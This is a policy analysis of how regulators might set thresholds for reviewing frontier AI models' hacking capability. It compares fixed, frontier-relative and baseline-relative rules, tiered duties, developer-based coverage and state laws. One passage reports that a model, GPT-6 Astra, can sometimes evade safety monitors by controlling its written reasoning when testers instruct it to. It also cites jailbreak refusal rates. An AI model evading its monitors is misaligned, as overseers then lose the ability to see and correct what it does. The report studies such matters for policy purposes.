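The agency also has to decide whether unreleased models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI has held back, can count as the leader. If they can, a company could lose or gain coverage because of a rival's model that it has never seen. If only released models count, the agency may compare new models with one that is no longer the best. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) suggests a compromise for thresholds based on computing power. The regulator notes the largest existing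 model at the start of a three-month period, and any model trained in that period meets the threshold if it uses at least a tenth as much computing power. Developers then know the level in advance, at least when it isn't classified.

A frontier-relative threshold is harder to measure than a fixed one because the agency compares two uncertain scores, and their errors combine. If each model's time horizon is uncertain by about 30%, the ratio between them is uncertain by about 42%. The test must also be hard enough to distinguish the best models from each other, which a fixed threshold doesn't require. On a benchmark where the leader scores 100%, every model that scores at least 50% is within a factor of two of the leader, however large the real difference in capability.

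### How many models each kind of threshold covers

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models that would pass fixed and frontier-relative compute thresholds up to 2028. They used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, and built the forecast in five steps:

1. The computing power used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
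2. Developers spend 40% of it on training models that they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. The largest model of each year takes somewhere between about 5% and 50% of that year's training compute.
4. Models within a factor of ten of the largest use about 90% of the training compute, models in the next factor of ten use about 9%, and so on.
5. A program draws models at random until each size group has used up its share, then counts them. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times.

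The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two rows count all models released by the end of each year, and the last two count only that year's new models.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations, total | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 operations, total | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
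| Within a factor of 10 of the largest, new | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
| Within a factor of about 3 of the largest, new | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |

By the median estimates, about 22 new models exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2025, and 48 do in 2028. The number within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute stays at about 15 a year.

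That steadiness comes mostly from the assumptions. Let *T* be a year's training compute and *s* the share that the largest model takes, so the largest model uses *sT*. Models within a factor of ten of it use about 0.9*T* between them. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, they average about 39% of the largest model's size, and their number is

0.9*T* / (0.39 × *sT*) = 0.9 / (0.39*s*).

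The total *T* cancels out, so growth in computing power doesn't change the count. The formula gives about 14 models with *s* at 16%, roughly the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale, and 46 with *s* at 5%. A frontier-relative threshold therefore covers a steady number of models only if the field stays about as concentrated as it is now, but Kumar and Manning expect more companies to train models at the largest scale.

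The historical counts offer some support. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, with no clear upward trend. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals contain all four numbers, but this is a weak check because they built the forecast using data that include those years.

The forecast does not carry over directly to the US framework. It counts models from every country and includes image and video generators, but omits models that weren't notable enough for the database. It also uses training compute, which is only a rough guide to hacking skill. Still, it is reasonable evidence that a frontier-relative threshold would keep reviewers' work predictable. If 15 models were covered each year, a team of 30 would have two person-years for each and wouldn't need to ask for more staff every year.

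### Dangerous models that drop out

Keeping the number steady means that models leave coverage without becoming safer. In the earlier invented example, attacks on a regional bank became feasible for a model with an 8-hour horizon. Suppose the leader reaches that level in January and *r* is 2. By June the leader's horizon is more than 16 hours, so another company can release an 8-hour model without review. The bank is no safer than it was in January, and more people can now get a model that could break into it.

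A sudden jump makes this worse. If one developer releases a model twice as capable as every other, all the others fall to the threshold or below it on the same day. Mythos Preview's jump in April 2026 could have had roughly this effect on models just behind it. A company slightly behind the leader would also have a reason to delay a release for a few weeks, until a rival's new model moved the threshold enough that the company's own model was no longer covered.

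A frontier-relative threshold can also be too strict. Some model is always the most capable, so the threshold always covers at least one, even if defences have improved so much that that model poses little danger.

Kumar and Manning acknowledge that whether a frontier-relative threshold is preferable depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. For hacking, the absolute level matters more, since a bank's firewall doesn't get stronger when a better model comes out. Relative position still matters because the best model is the most likely to find flaws that nobody has found before, which makes it a sensible choice for deep testing. A frontier-relative rule therefore allocates reviewers' time reasonably well but is a poor way to decide which models are safe to release without review.

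### Covering models that add to the baseline

A baseline-relative threshold compares a model with what attackers can already get. It covers any model whose ability is greater than *b* × *B*, where *B* is the ability of the best model that anyone can download and *b* is a margin of at least 1. If open-weight models trail the leader by 4 to 7 months, as AISI estimated in July 2026, the leader's ability, measured by time horizon, is about 1.8 to 2.8 times theirs. The threshold would cover the leader if *b* were 1, but if *b* were 2, it would do so only while open-weight models were more than 4.7 months behind.

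This amounts to the lower bound of the two-bounds test, updated automatically as open models improve.

The United States briefly adopted a rule of this kind for exports. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. The threshold was in effect the higher of 10^26 operations and the level of the best open model, so it could rise automatically but not fall below 10^26.

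Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests how much the second level could matter. They expected about 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, about 27 of them above 10^27. If a developer published a model trained with 10^27 operations, and regulators judged power by training compute, about two-thirds of the 81 models would fall outside the control. Their headline figure for the rule doesn't account for this, so it may well overestimate how many models would have needed licences.

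In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies were due to comply with most of it. The department said the rule burdened American companies and harmed relations with countries placed in a second tier. Neither objection was about the exemption for models weaker than the best open one. The rule ended before anyone could see how that exemption worked, so the withdrawal is not evidence against the idea.

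The baseline differs by skill. Kimi K3, for example, completed AISI's simulated company network once but was far behind the leading US models at writing exploits. If the agency treated Kimi K3's success on the network as the baseline for every skill, it could exempt closed models that write exploits far better than any open one. The agency would need a separate baseline for each skill and would cover any model that exceeded any one of them.

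Another difficulty is that this rule covers only models that add to the danger. If an open model becomes capable enough to endanger hospitals, the threshold rises above that level, and closed models of similar ability are no longer covered, just as the danger to hospitals increases. That works for a threshold meant to restrict models, but not for one meant to give defenders a head start, since a closed model of similar ability may still find flaws that the open one missed.

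### Five models under three thresholds

A worked example shows how the three kinds of threshold differ. Suppose there are five models, all invented:

- **Alder**, closed, released in month 0, with an 80% horizon of 8 hours;
- **Beech**, open-weight, already available in month 0, with a horizon of 3 hours;
- **Cedar**, closed, released in month 6, with a horizon of 19 hours;
- **Dogwood**, open-weight, released in month 12, with a horizon of 20 hours;
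- **Elm**, closed, released in month 12, with a horizon of 47 hours.

Alder, Cedar and Elm are each the leading model in turn, and their horizons double every 4.7 months. The fixed threshold is a horizon of 8 hours. The frontier-relative threshold covers any model with at least half the leader's horizon. The baseline-relative threshold covers any model with a longer horizon than the best open model already available. At each date, the agency checks every model, including those already released.

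| Month | Fixed at 8 hours | At least half the leader's horizon | Above the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alder | Alder | Alder |
| 6 | Alder, Cedar | Cedar | Alder, Cedar |
| 12, before Dogwood's release | Alder, Cedar, Dogwood, Elm | Elm | Alder, Cedar, Dogwood, Elm |
| 12, after Dogwood's release | Alder, Cedar, Dogwood, Elm | Elm | Elm |

All three rules agree in month 0, which is probably why they are easy to confuse when an agency chooses its first threshold. In month 6, the frontier-relative rule no longer covers Alder because Cedar exists. But Cedar is closed, and an attacker who can't get past its developer's safeguards gains nothing from it. Alder is still much more capable than any model that people can download, so the baseline-relative rule rightly keeps it covered.

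In month 12, Alder and Cedar leave coverage under the baseline-relative rule, this time for a good reason. Anyone can now download a 20-hour model, so continuing to restrict a 19-hour one would be futile. The fixed threshold by then covers four of the five models, including both new releases. That is close to blanket coverage, but all four can still break into the bank if its defences haven't changed.

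Dogwood is the most awkward case. The frontier-relative rule never covers it because its horizon is less than half of Elm's, even though that horizon is two and a half times as long as the one that triggered coverage a year earlier. The baseline-relative rule covers Dogwood only before release, when the best available open model is Beech and Dogwood can do tasks nearly seven times as long. After release, Dogwood becomes the baseline, so an agency that waited until then to apply the rule would conclude that Dogwood added nothing.

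### When a rival's release changes a developer's safeguards

Developers also compare themselves with rivals in their own safety policies. These clauses generally change the safeguards that apply above the capability threshold, not the threshold itself, but the reasoning is the same as for a baseline-relative threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of its own models if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published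 it.

The third condition limits how far safeguards can fall. If every developer followed it, none could have weaker safeguards than the least careful company, and OpenAI would presumably have to tighten its safeguards again if that company strengthened its own. But a new, less careful developer would lower the limit for everyone.

Confirming a rival's safeguards may also be harder than the clause suggests. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future*, which followed its September 2026 pause in training, that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. OpenAI can test a rival's public filters, but it can't easily see how the rival monitors accounts or protects its weights. If it interprets "rigorously" strictly, it might seldom be able to use the clause.

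OpenAI may change these terms. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the April 2025 version to classify Astra as Critical. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include an updated Model Spec, its guide to how models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes newer practices such as a safety review before each new stage of a model's use. The clause on rivals therefore seems to have stayed in force until at least mid-November.

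Anthropic's policy has changed more. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it fell short. The October 2024 version already included an exception under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own.

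Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer stop development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company has largely replaced hard commitments with its own judgement that a release's benefits exceed its risks, though he would rather it change the policy openly than quietly. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic also announced that, since April, the policy has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, request outside review of its risk reports. An outside reviewer could at least ask how much risk has built up over several releases.

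Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also warned in 2025 that one developer's security measures are worth much less if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them. This is true of stolen weights, since a thief needs only one poorly protected copy. The warning is at least as good a reason to set common standards as it is for a developer to lower its own.

### How small exceptions add up

The most serious objection to comparing a model with what is already available is that each release can raise the baseline used to judge the next. Suppose an agency exempts any model less than 25% better than the baseline because such a small improvement seems harmless. A developer releases an open model just under the limit, which raises the baseline by nearly 25%, and then another developer does the same. After ten such releases, the baseline is about 9.3 times (1.25^10) its original level. Each exemption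 was defensible on its own, but the agency has reviewed none of the models, and nobody has decided that a ninefold increase is acceptable.

Removing the margin stops this climb, because an exempt model then can't exceed the baseline. Risk can still build up in other ways. Ten models of equal ability give attackers ten sets of filters to try, and competition between them lowers the price of an attack. Companies may also drop their safeguards in response to one another. If one company removes its filters, four others may each conclude that their own filters now achieve little and remove them too. If the first company later restores its filters, attackers can still use the other four unfiltered models.

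OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully increase overall risk helps only if the company measures the increase from a fixed point. Almost any single adjustment looks small if the starting point is the world just after the rival's release. The Preparedness Framework has a fixed point for biology, where a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. A model released in 2026 can't stay below High merely because one from 2025 was just as helpful. For hacking, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to scaling up attacks, but the framework gives no date for "existing". One could argue that once one model has removed a bottleneck, the next model removes nothing. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used this argument, since it has kept rating its main models High.

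There are three useful replies to the objection, though each has a cost.

**An absolute floor.** The agency covers every model above some level of ability, whatever else is available, so that dangers are still examined after they become common. Once open models pass the floor, the agency should use it only to require testing and early access for defenders, not to justify restrictions. OpenAI's recent proposal is similar. It would require all developers to show sufficient safeguards before they go beyond successive capability thresholds, partly so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage. The thresholds would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Perplexity is too general to serve as a threshold for hacking, because training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of text overall.

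Under a **cap on cumulative change**, the agency records the baseline on a fixed date and allows automatic increases only up to, say, twice that level. With steps of 25%, three releases would bring the baseline to 1.95 times the original. A fourth would bring it to 2.44 times, so officials would have to decide whether to allow it. The cap can't stop anyone from publishing an open model, but it prevents the agency from adjusting to each one without considering the total. This seems the best of the three replies because it adds little work and requires a decision only when an increase would exceed the cap.

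**Public notice.** OpenAI promises to announce any reduction in its safeguards, so outsiders could in principle add up the reductions. They can't do this for the US framework, because *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish it. The agencies could keep the threshold secret and still publish how far it had moved, for example by announcing that it was now 1.6 times its August 2026 level, which would tell an attacker almost nothing. Notice alone doesn't stop risk from accumulating, but it gives Congress and outside researchers a chance to object.

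### Whether the exemption for open models fits either rule

The reported framework exempts US open-weight models. Under a frontier-relative rule, the exemption makes little difference as long as open models are well behind. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best US models in August. On AISI's company network, Kimi K3 lags by about five months in average steps, which would put it just outside a margin of two, but by only three months in completing the network at least once, which would put it inside. The exemption doesn't affect Kimi K3, since the framework covers only US developers, but a US company could release a similar model.

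If an American open model did come close to the leader, exempting it would contradict the rule, because a frontier-relative test measures only how capable a model is. The government may have other reasons for the exemption, to do with industrial policy. American open models compete with Chinese ones, and a review could push users towards the Chinese models. Ramkumar describes the exemption as part of an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation.

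Under a baseline-relative rule, exempting an open model is consistent only after its release, when it has become part of the baseline and nobody can recall the copies. Releasing an open model that exceeds the baseline gives attackers all of its abilities permanently, while a closed model of the same ability gives them only what gets past its developer's safeguards. If the agency reviews models because of what they add to the baseline, it has more reason to review Dogwood in month 11 than to review Elm.

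The exemption also makes the cumulative problem worse. Unreviewed open models would raise the baseline, and the higher baseline would then exempt closed models from review. A company with both kinds could publish a strong open model and thereby exempt its own closed model of similar ability. An agency that wants a threshold relative to the baseline should therefore ask developers to submit open models shortly before release, when defenders can still fix some of the flaws a model finds and the developer can still reconsider the release.

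## Using several tiers, or covering developers instead of models

An agency could set several thresholds instead of one, with heavier duties at each higher one, or it could cover a company because of its size and require reports on everything the company develops. Both designs stay useful when every frontier release is above the lowest threshold, though someone still has to decide which models are dangerous.

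### A light duty for all and a heavy one for a few

In a tiered system, the lowest tier can cover every frontier model. It might require only a short notice giving the model's release date, its scores on a few standard tests, its safeguards, and whether the developer will publish the weights. Blanket coverage does no harm here, because reviewers want to know about every frontier model before they choose which to put through a standard test and which few to examine for the full 30 days.

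If a team of 30 reviewers divided its time equally among 24 releases a year, each release would get about 456 person-days. With tiers, the team might spend 2 person-days on each of the 24 notices, 100 on each of eight standard tests, and the maximum of 900 on each of the four most capable models. That is 48 + 800 + 3,600 = 4,448 of the year's 10,950 person-days. The most capable models would get about twice as much time as under equal treatment, and the team would still have more than half its time left for overlapping reviews and retesting older models.

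This works only if the notice stays short, because every question an agency adds applies to every release, including those of small models such as GPT-5.3 Instant.

### What OpenAI's High and Critical levels require

OpenAI has used tiers for its own models for several years. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the 2025 revision reduced them to two levels, each tied to specific commitments. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

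The table summarises the cyber levels in OpenAI's framework. A hardened system is one that its owner has made unusually difficult to attack, and a zero-day is a software flaw that the supplier does not yet know about.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Ability (either is enough) | Automates whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and writes working exploits, without human help |
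| | Automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal |
| Duties | Security controls on the model; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Safeguards during development, whatever the release plans; a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate standards |

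These definitions require a good deal of judgement because they don't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "reasonably hardened" target is. The levels can also be hard to tell apart. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High in plainer language as including models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which is close to the first test for Critical. The two then differ mostly in the number of systems and how much a person has to help. The duties are vague as well. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, objects that the High standard does not make clear how much assurance would be enough.

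OpenAI's main releases soon all reached its High capability level, so the level no longer distinguished between them. The company had expected this and, after testing a model it had released in November 2025, was already planning as though every new model could reach High. The level still triggered safeguards at each launch, and OpenAI says it strengthened them each time. A lower tier can therefore remain useful even when new models routinely reach it.

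### How OpenAI released Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and found and used two zero-days in the process. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

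OpenAI nevertheless released Astra broadly on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The company restricted particular uses instead of withholding the whole model. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work, with more defenders to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version that refuses such requests, backed by classifiers and monitoring.

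The split depends on those safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a determined attacker can make many attempts, and the other safeguards have to catch what the model lets through. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. If this trend continues, monitoring will be a weaker reason for releasing the next model in the same way.

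Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may have to review a flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. These interruptions are still much less disruptive than withholding the model from everyone.

All this evidence comes from OpenAI, which also decided that its safeguards were good enough. A government copying the split release would want someone other than the developer to make that decision.

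### The highest tier fills too

Adding a tier only delays blanket coverage. If a higher threshold requires four times the time horizon of the one below it, and horizons double every 4.7 months, each developer reaches the higher threshold 9.4 months after the lower one. After that, the top tier again fails to separate the leading releases. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so a model far stronger than Astra would get the same label.

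An agency could keep adding tiers, but it would have to work quickly. Suppose a rival enters the top tier six months after the leader. For the top tier to keep covering only the leader, the agency needs a new threshold by then, about 2.4 times as high. If the new test takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, work on it has to start within a month of the leader's entry. Over three years, the agency would need six new tiers, the last with a threshold about 200 times as high as the original. A threshold of 8 hours would become about 1,600 hours, most of a person's working year.

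A new tier also needs duties, and OpenAI's experience shows the problem with defining them late. Its 2025 framework didn't specify safeguards for a Critical model, but required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified them. According to Axios, most of the document dated back to 2023, when models at that level were still hypothetical. Eleven days after the company's first warning about Astra in August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for going beyond the existing framework.

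OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. Whether this satisfied the halt clause is debatable. By the time OpenAI formally placed Astra at Critical, it had new safeguards to describe, but it had to develop them while holding back a finished or nearly finished product. For example, it expanded the monitoring of its own training and testing, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

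OpenAI went from its first warning to a designation in 25 days. A government that has to consult several agencies and negotiate with companies would probably need longer, so it should write the duties for the next tier when the first model enters the current one. It should also be able to name a further serious harm that the new tier guards against. Otherwise the tier only helps divide up reviewers' time, and a ranking of models would do that just as well.

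### The case for covering developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose covering large AI companies instead of particular models. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems.

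Their first argument is that the list of leading companies changes much more slowly than the models do, so the law needs updating less often. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train but was better at programming than many frontier models. A spending threshold would have covered OpenAI even though a threshold based on training compute would have missed the model.

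Training compute is also becoming hard to define. Developers generate training data with models, restart failed runs, and may soon have models that keep learning after release. A regulator has to decide whether to count the compute used for each of these, and two states could decide differently. Spending also raises accounting questions, but courts and regulators have long experience with those.

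A developer-based law can also cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as a foreign government stealing a valuable training method or an employee sabotaging the company's security systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers constantly retrain and combine models, so it is often unclear what counts as a new model. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or using, and report major decisions in between. These reports would cover models it never releases, which the US framework can miss.

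They also object to capability thresholds themselves. If finding a dangerous ability brings legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it. The voluntary US framework has this weakness, because a developer can choose whether to ask the government for a determination.

Some of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case is weaker for hacking than for AI risk in general. They argued in July 2025 that dangerous properties were too poorly understood to serve as triggers, and their main example was models that deceive their developers. Testers can now measure hacking skill well enough to tell GPT-5.6 Sol from Astra, even if they can't place every model precisely. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept that a trigger based on clearly dangerous capabilities might be reasonable if legislators wrote it cautiously.

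### Small firms, harmless models and open weights

A small company could develop a dangerous model and remain below the spending threshold. If costs halve every 6.5 months, as the figures from Pilz and colleagues imply, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop would cost about $22 million three years later. That rate is only a rough guide for hacking, but it is clear enough that costs are falling. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They still think covering the largest developers is necessary, because new risks will appear first in the most advanced systems. They would also invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

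The opposite problem is that a spending threshold can cover large companies whose models are harmless. The proposed definition excludes some of them because it covers only general-purpose AI and not, for example, a system that processes insurance claims. Whether covering the others is a serious problem depends on the duty. Spending is a good reason to require a quarterly report, which a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can easily afford. It is a poor reason to delay releases, because a 30-day delay for each harmless model would be a real burden with no benefit.

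The proposal fits open-weight models less well than closed ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail, and contrast both with drug makers, whose products don't change after they ship. The comparison with banks suits closed models, because the developer runs them and can change them at any time. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a company with ten employees can retrain the model for hacking without spending anywhere near $1 billion. The law could require tests before publication, but afterward it would cover the original developer and not the company that retrained the model.

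Companies might also split their spending between subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. This is probably the easiest objection to answer, because banking regulators already treat companies under common control as a single company, and there are so few firms at the frontier that an attempt at evasion would be obvious.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that combine a test for models with a test for companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template of definitions and thresholds. Under this template, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and a company that trains one is a frontier developer. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have additional obligations.

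According to BillTrack50 (2025), New York's original bill defined frontier models by 10^26 operations and a development cost of $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the law closer to California's. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* reports that these amendments added the $500 million revenue test.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
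|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 7 July 2026 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Updating the definitions | Yearly recommendations, first due by 1 January 2027 | No yearly duty reported; a state office can make rules | Yearly report with any recommended updates, first due by 1 January 2029 |

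SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A large developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. It must send the state a summary of any risk assessments of models it uses internally about every three months.

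The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has nearly the same definitions but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 2027 and publish a risk framework from 2028. Its audit requirement has no equivalent in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under it.

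None of these laws sets a threshold for hacking skill. California and Illinois instead require large developers to define their own capability thresholds, which may have several tiers. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. A law that covers developers based on their size can therefore lead them to publish capability thresholds, but each company chooses its own levels.

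A revenue test also differs from Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of research spending. A company with $2 billion from investors and no customers would meet their spending test but would not count as large under the state laws. A company with enough revenue from other businesses would count as large as soon as it trained a frontier model. California and Illinois include the revenue of affiliated companies, which makes it harder to avoid the larger duties by setting up a subsidiary.

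Most duties still apply only to frontier models, so a small model like o1-mini could remain outside the law even if its developer is covered. Retrained open models may also remain outside it. California defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 test. A small company that retrains someone else's open model for hacking probably doesn't qualify, even though the model's total includes the original training run. The Illinois definition is slightly looser and might include such a company.

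Both laws exclude risks posed by information that people can find elsewhere in similar form, but only if the other source is not itself a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's dangerous output by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same answer. This prevents each release from raising the baseline for the next, at least for information.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It has to consider federal and international thresholds, how simple a definition is, whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify coverage. These factors favour compute and revenue over hacking skill, which nobody can measure before training and outsiders often can't verify. The legislature would have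 to pass any change the department recommends. Needing legislation is less of a problem for a revenue threshold than for a capability threshold, because a revenue test separates large companies from small ones for much longer than a fixed time horizon separates new models.

### Combining the two

Company size is a reasonable basis for reporting, and a model's ability is a better basis for testing it or limiting access. An agency could combine them in three rules:

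1. A company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI, counting its affiliates, reports on its models' capabilities every three months and gives notice before each major release. Its reports include internal models.
2. Any model that completes The Last Ones at least once in ten runs with its safeguards off goes to the government for testing, and then to selected defenders before release. This applies to companies of every size and to open-weight models.
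3. If a tested model can also write working exploits for zero-days in well-defended systems, and no open-weight model can, the developer limits that ability to approved defenders. It releases the rest of the model once outside testers find that the safeguards work.

The first rule would almost certainly cover SpaceX and Meta without settling whether their models are "state-of-the-art". The second rule needs a cheap public screening test that a small company can run, because the government may not otherwise know the model exists. A company could skip that test or run it badly, which makes this rule weaker than the one for large developers. The second and third thresholds would need updating, but the reports would continue even if an update came late. Making any of this mandatory under federal law would require new legislation, because the order rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance.

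**Claude Fable 5**, Anthropic's model from June 2026, would very probably have gone to testing, since it shared a base with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview had already completed The Last Ones. Testers would have tried to get past Fable 5's filter before release and might have found the weakness that Amazon's researchers reportedly found within days. Anthropic could then have fixed it before launch. The fix might have delayed the launch, but customers would not have lost a working product for 18 days. If Stamos is right that the weakness exposed only what other models already offered, even the delay might have been unnecessary.

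OpenAI would have released GPT-6 Astra much as it did, broadly, with advanced cyber work reserved for a small group. But outside testers would have judged the safeguards, and the government would have received regular reports on the model during its development.

An American rule would have limited reach over a foreign model such as Kimi K3. The model's single completion of The Last Ones meets the test in the second rule, but its developer, Moonshot, is Chinese and would not have to submit it before release unless the United States could enforce that obligation. Otherwise, American agencies could only test the published model, as NIST did, and record the higher baseline. If a US company had developed the same model, defenders would have received it before the public. The company could then have published the weights, because Kimi K3's weak results at writing exploits seem to put it well short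 of the third rule. Under the framework reported in August 2026, the same American model would have been exempt from review.

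## Designating models, removing them and spotting a failing threshold

Besides a threshold, the agencies need a procedure for applying it to each model, and Executive Order 14409 provides only the beginning of one. The text in the Federal Register has no procedure for appealing a designation or removing a model from the category, and its closing provisions give no one a right to enforce the order against the government.

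### From notice to decision

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, instead of early checkpoints. A nearly finished model gives a more reliable score, but its developer finds out late whether the threshold covers it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants developers to be able to predict whether a model will be covered before its training run ends. A capability threshold doesn't let them predict this with certainty, but they could make a decent forecast by running a public screening test on an early checkpoint.

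The timetable below would fit the whole sequence into 30 days. The dates are illustrative.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 60 days before handover | The developer gives notice of the release, with scores for an early checkpoint |
| 0 | The developer hands over a nearly final model, with and without safeguards |
| 5 | The agency finishes a screening test and clears models far below the threshold |
| 20 | The agency finishes full tests on the remaining models |
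| 22 | The agency sends its decision with written reasons |
| 29 | Time runs out for a challenge and any repeat tests |
| 30 | The agency settles the release conditions, and trusted partners get the model |

This is tighter than the order requires. Read literally, the order allows the government 30 days of access after it determines that a model is covered, so a developer could wait considerably longer. But 15 days of full testing is feasible if the agency prepares. At the pace of GPT-6 Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy range, the agency would need about 13 copies of the range to complete 100 runs in 15 days.

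According to Nolan, submitted models will stay in high-security environments that log all access, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". She takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, though it might mean government employees. If she is right, the rule would stop a company from using an untested model internally, which is useful. It could also stop the company's engineers from fixing problems the reviewers find, so the agency should let a few engineers keep working on the model.

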